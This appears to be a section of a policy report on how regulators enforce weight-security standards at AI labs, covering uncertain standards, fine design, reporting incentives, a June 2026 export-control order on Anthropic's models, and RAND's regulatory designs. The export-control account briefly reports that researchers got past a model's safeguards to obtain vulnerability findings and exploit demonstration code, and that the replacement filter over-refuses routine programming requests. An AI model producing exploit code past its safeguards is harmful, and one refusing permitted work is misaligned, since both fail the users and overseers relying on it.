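Better inspections and larger fines make labs more likely to comply with the standard, but they can also lead a lab to exceed it. The extra security can still be worthwhile, because the government may have set the standard too low and outsiders benefit from the added protection. Enforcement becomes excessive when the extra security costs more than it is worth to everyone it protects. A lab is especially likely to overspend in this way if it can't tell what the regulator will accept.

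### When nobody knows what the rule requires

Suppose a regulator wants each lab to spend 100 on security, but the law requires only "adequate" security. An assessor decides what is adequate, and a lab that falls short is fined 200. The lab expects the assessor to require between 80 and 120, with every figure equally likely. If the lab spends 100, it has a 50 per cent chance of a fine, so its expected cost is 200. Each further unit it spends lowers the chance of a fine by 2.5 percentage points, which saves 5 in expected fines. The lab therefore spends 120, which removes the risk of a fine.

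If the assessor's figure could instead fall anywhere between 0 and 300, each unit would lower the chance of a fine by only a third of a percentage point and save about 0.67 in expected fines. Since every unit costs more than it saves, the lab would pay the fine and buy only the security it wants for its own reasons.

| Assessor's figure | Fine | Lab's cheapest spending | Expected cost, including fines |
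|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 to 120 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 0 to 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0 to 300 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| 80 to 120 | 2 per missing unit | 100 | 110 |
| 0 to 300 | 1.5 per missing unit | 100 | 200 |

With a fixed fine, the lab in this example either spends enough to be sure of avoiding the fine or spends nothing, whichever costs less. A regulator who sees labs ignoring a vague rule might raise the fine from 200 to 350, but the lab would then go from spending nothing to spending 300, which is three times what the regulator wanted.

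Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) analyses how uncertain rules can lead to too much or too little compliance. Their 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, traces this to two opposing effects. A company that may escape punishment has too little reason to be careful. But if extra care also makes punishment less likely, the company has an additional reason to take it, because it may avoid the whole penalty.

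Suppose a company is already as careful as society would want and has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay for harm of 100. Another unit of care costs 1 and reduces the harm by 1, which saves the company 0.5 on average. If that unit also lowers the chance of liability by 2 percentage points, the total saving is 2.5, which is more than the unit costs, so the company becomes more careful than it should be. If it lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, the total saving is 0.7, and the company takes too little care.

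These distortions can arise even if assessors make unbiased mistakes. In the second row of the table, the assessor is as likely to ask for too little as too much, yet the lab spends 20 more than the regulator wants. Calfee and Craswell also find that risk-averse companies tend to overcomply more. A lab might be risk-averse even if its shareholders can bear a fine, because the manager who signs the compliance report could lose her job.

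The regulator can correct the distortion by making the fine proportional to the lab's shortfall, as in the last two rows of the table. When the lab spends 100 and the assessor's figure lies between 80 and 120, spending another unit saves 2 in fines if the assessor requires more than 100. The chance of that is one half, so the extra unit saves 1 on average, exactly what it costs. The same method works for the vaguer rule, with a fine of 1.5 per missing unit. If the regulator uses the wrong rate because it misjudges how vague the rule is, the lab spends 93 or 150, which is closer to the target than some results of a fixed fine.

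Another correction is to move the official standard. If the regulator wants the lab to spend 100 and knows that assessors' figures vary by 20 either way, it can tell them to aim for 80. Their figures will then range from 60 to 100, and with a fine of 200 the lab will spend 100. Calfee and Craswell warn that either correction may be hard to administer, since the regulator has to know how large a correction to make.

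Making the rule clearer avoids this difficulty. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on legal uncertainty, companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) explains that clarity matters most to companies when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations, because that is when greater uncertainty harms them.

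The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity. Because labs can't be sure what that means, stronger enforcement may take them from spending too little to spending too much. Suppose a lab would be fined €1.2 billion for any shortfall and thinks adequate security could cost anything up to €1 billion. If the chance of punishment for a shortfall is only 10 per cent, the rule leads to no extra spending. If punishment is certain, the lab spends the full €1 billion, even if officials would have accepted half that. The Code of Practice reduces this risk for labs that sign it, though phrases such as "as appropriate" leave some uncertainty.

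### Other ways to enforce too much

A regulator whose only strong sanction is suspension may have no suitable response to an ordinary violation. Shutting down a lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue would cost it about $110 million a day. Officials may overlook a late security repair because a shutdown seems excessive, or they may order the shutdown and do more harm than the late repair. A lab that fears a shutdown may accept any demand an official makes, even one the law doesn't support. In the American regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators used their harshest sanctions sparingly. They usually gave companies a chance to fix a problem first, and most seemed to reserve punishment for violations that were serious, repeated or wilfully negligent.

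Heavy penalties can also discourage a lab from reporting incidents. Suppose a lab discovers that an intruder has copied part of its weights because of a security lapse. If it reports the theft, it will pay a $50 million fine for the lapse. If it stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $200 million, for an expected cost of $20 million. Staying silent is cheaper, and the government loses the chance to warn other labs. Raising both fines in proportion would not help. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the regulator would have to charge less than $20 million for a lapse that the lab reports promptly, or more than $500 million for hiding one.

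Small developers may be unable to afford a standard that large labs can easily meet. An earlier example assumed that proving compliance costs $4 million a year. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a lab earning $40 billion and 4 per cent for one earning $100 million. If the smaller lab also had to pay for all of RAND's 262 SL3 controls at the assumed $0.5 million each, the controls alone would cost $131 million, which is more than its revenue.

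Defence contracting provides some evidence of this problem. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, consider the security rules a significant barrier to winning federal contracts. Some avoid defence work altogether. The government has responded with free counselling and training where it can't relax the requirements. A revenue threshold like California's protects small labs more fully, but it exempts them even if their models are dangerous.

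Some inexpensive security controls take up a lot of researchers' time. If 2,000 researchers each spend 15 minutes of an eight-hour day waiting for permission to use the weights, the lab loses the work of about 62 people. At the $1 million per engineer-year assumed earlier, that is $62 million a year, none of which appears in the security budget. A regulator who looks only at that budget will underestimate what the rule costs and may make it too strict.

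### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government can quickly stop a lab from offering a model. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or transferring them to any foreign person. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

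Anthropic had released both products three days earlier. They use the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

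Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers used it to get the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

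David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later said its tests had confirmed this, and that even less capable models could produce the demonstration code.

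#### Its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

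The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, a regulation, covers exports for military-intelligence use by a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

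These grounds probably don't cover people who use a model over the internet. American law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that customers can use the answers to train an imitation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this because the rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as such an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

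In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The weights themselves are a clearer case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", so the department could probably require a licence before Anthropic gave a foreign employee access to them.

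#### How it ended

The department partly relaxed the order on 26 June. After evaluating the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, it let Anthropic provide Mythos to approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for 19.

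In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, especially in routine programming work.

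#### What it means for a security floor

The order seems to have concerned access to the models through Anthropic's own service. The published reasons do not include a theft of weights or a weakness in how Anthropic stored them, and no American law set a minimum standard of protection that Anthropic could have breached. So the case is not evidence that a minimum security standard for weights leads to excessive punishment.

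The order is evidence that a government without clear rules can impose a severe sanction. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece opposing the order, points out that ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary review of new models. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, the company could not tell even from official approval what would satisfy the government three days later. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

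Whether the order was excessive depends mainly on how dangerous the bypass was. Going 19 days without the models may have been reasonable to close a serious gap, if Sacks was right. But if Anthropic was right, the order removed a useful product while other models with the same abilities stayed online. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Anthropic wanted its products back and the administration had already blacklisted the company on national security grounds in a dispute over military uses of its models.

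The order may also have made other labs more cautious. That month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive said the process was not optimal. OpenAI may have agreed for other reasons, but a lab that has just seen a rival lose its best models has a strong incentive to accept a request it could legally refuse.

A similar order that covered only weights would not affect ordinary customers but could still be too strict. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and that in the long run it would make it very difficult for American labs to hire foreign talent. Excluding every foreign employee would reduce the number of people who could steal the weights, but vetting each person would probably achieve much of this while losing fewer researchers.

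CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by William Reinsch, who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, applies the history of export controls to the case. Reinsch argues that weak controls let dangerous technology reach hostile states, while overly strict ones deprive American companies of revenue and encourage foreign buyers to develop alternatives. He says strict controls had these effects with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. The danger of being too strict applies less to weight security, because a lab can guard its weights closely and still sell access to the model. But if security makes the model much slower or more expensive, customers may switch to other suppliers.

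### RAND's four designs

Just Security suggests that, without broader AI rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. In their 2025 study, Mitch and colleagues describe four illustrative, untested alternatives. The ratings of security and burden are the researchers' judgements.

| Design | Labs covered | Strictness | Verification | Burden on labs | Main risk |
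|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Highest, with protection against foreign states | Government audits, inspections and staged attacks | Heavy | Over-enforcement, especially of smaller developers |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Depends on the data and decisions involved | Outside assessors, regular scans and incident reports | Medium | Under-enforcement at labs that don't sell to agencies |
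| Industry certification | Labs that join | Probably lower, to attract members | Outside assessors and a committee of the industry body | Light | Under-enforcement |
| Voluntary collaboration | Labs that take part | Each lab decides | No common check | None imposed | Under-enforcement |

#### Government-enforced standards

In the strictest design, Congress gives a new institute within the Commerce Department the power to set and enforce security requirements. The institute sorts developers into three tiers by how much computation they use to train a model. The highest tier starts above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws, and the middle tier starts at 10²³. A five-member board can set different thresholds.

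All covered labs must take a basic set of prescribed measures, which could roughly match SL3. Labs in the highest tier must also achieve outcomes, such as preventing a sophisticated foreign state from stealing the weights, but can choose how. Mitch and colleagues suggest that these outcomes could correspond to SL3 and SL4. An assessor can easily confirm the prescribed measures, and a lab facing a foreign intelligence service can adapt its defences. But the lab may not know when it has done enough to achieve an outcome, and that kind of uncertainty leads to spending 120 or nothing.

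The institute can reduce this uncertainty by approving a lab's plan before it inspects the lab. Each lab in the upper two tiers examines its weaknesses and submits a plan for meeting the standards. If the institute explains its decision, the lab learns what the institute considers enough before it spends most of the money. Approval shouldn't exempt the lab from liability, because the lab might then do less of its other security work.

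The tiers could require too much security for some models and too little for others. If the basic measures match SL3, even a developer with a small, harmless model may have to take them, although it can certify its own compliance. Requiring less of the lowest tier would avoid this. At the top, a fixed threshold will gradually miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, the rate mentioned earlier, developers could match a model just above the top threshold with a tenth of the computing power about 27 months later. Their models would then fall into the middle tier, which doesn't require developers to stop foreign states.

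To check compliance, the institute requires labs to report significant security incidents within 72 hours, scan their networks regularly, and submit a risk report every quarter. Its staff also interview lab employees and compare each lab's practices with its plan. Government experts, for example from the National Security Agency, stage attacks on some labs, and employees can report violations confidentially. The highest tier faces the most frequent checks. These methods would reveal much more than a lab's own reports, but they would require specialists that regulators already struggle to hire.

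#### Corrective plans and graduated fines

When a lab fails an audit, the institute usually gives it a corrective plan with deadlines, such as 90 days for a moderate problem and 30 days for a critical one. The institute checks progress every month, and a lab that fixes everything pays no fine. This prevents an honest mistake from becoming an expensive dispute. But a thief might exploit a critical weakness in far less than 30 days, so the institute should be able to require immediate temporary precautions, such as disconnecting the affected servers.

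If the lab doesn't carry out the plan, the institute can fine it according to how serious the violation is and whether it continues:

| Violation | Example | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report or missing documents | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to use core security measures | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | $10 million, plus for instance $5 million a day until the lab fixes the problem |

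Total fines would have a ceiling, for example 2 per cent of yearly revenue, which is $800 million for a company with revenue of $40 billion. After the initial $10 million, fines of $5 million a day would take 158 days to reach that ceiling. During those five months, the company would have a reason to finish the repair sooner. After that, further delay would add nothing to its fines.

A lab with revenue of $500 million would reach its $10 million ceiling with the initial fine alone. The ceiling protects the lab from ruin, but it also removes the daily incentive to comply. The larger company might still find it cheaper to pay $800 million than to comply with a very expensive standard. The institute therefore needs a stronger sanction for labs that would rather pay. It could suspend their training or deployment until they resolved critical problems, and it could also publish the violation.

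This gradual approach lets the institute respond to each kind of violation without making suspension the usual response. The institute could also reduce the fine when a lab discloses a problem before anyone else discovers it, to avoid discouraging reports.

#### Authorization, certification and collaboration

The second design would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. If a lab passed an outside assessor's tests, officials would authorize its models for a limited period. The requirements would be stricter for a model that analyzes top-secret data than for one that helps with personnel decisions. According to Mitch and colleagues, developers can currently offer their models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. Authorization could extend the controls to those systems, which matters because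 a thief may look for the weights where researchers work on them.

A lab could avoid these requirements by giving up federal business, so the design would not cover a careless lab with only private customers. Officials can order corrections or withdraw the authorization, but the design does not include fines as a middle option. For a lab that depends on agencies, losing a large contract over a modest violation would be excessive, and officials who rely on the model might prefer to ignore it.

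Under the third design, labs would form an organisation that writes standards and certifies the members that meet them. Engineers from the labs would know which measures work and which would needlessly slow research. But members might favour easy standards, and the worst penalty would be losing a certificate and having the violation made public. Mitch and colleagues found that industry bodies in electricity and card payments still depended on government-authorised powers, which an AI body would lack. The standards could also become excessive if customers began to demand the certificate, because large labs could use their influence to require measures that small competitors could not afford.

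Voluntary collaboration, the fourth design, offers labs the government help described earlier but cannot make a careless lab use it. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if the risk is smaller or the labs' commercial incentives are strong enough.

### Resident examiners and independent auditors

A government could also place its own examiners in each lab permanently, as American regulators have long done at nuclear power plants and large banks. An examiner on site can notice a forgotten copy of the weights long before the next yearly audit. The lab can also ask her what a vague requirement means before it spends money on the wrong measure, so she could reduce both kinds of error.

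Placing three examiners at each of ten labs, at €250,000 per examiner, would cost a modest €7.5 million a year. Moving examiners between labs every few years would help keep them from growing too close to the staff. An examiner could also go beyond the law by treating personal preferences as requirements, and a lab might comply to keep the relationship friendly. To prevent this, the regulator could require examiners to put their demands in writing and let labs appeal to someone outside the inspection team. Because examiners would know a great deal about a lab's defences, they would need the same vetting as its own staff.

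Using independent auditors requires fewer government employees, but the auditors' incentives depend on who hires them. Suppose a lab hires its own auditor. A strict audit has a 50 per cent chance of losing the auditor a client worth $3 million, while a lenient one has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a $50 million lawsuit after a theft. The expected cost to the auditor is $1.5 million for a strict audit and $1 million for a lenient one, so she has a reason to be lenient. If the regulator assigns and pays the auditor, the lab can't dismiss her for being strict. But she may then demand unnecessary measures, because she could be sued over a theft and loses nothing by wasting the lab's money. The regulator could repeat a random sample of audits and penalise auditors both for missing serious weaknesses and for demanding measures that the standard doesn't require.
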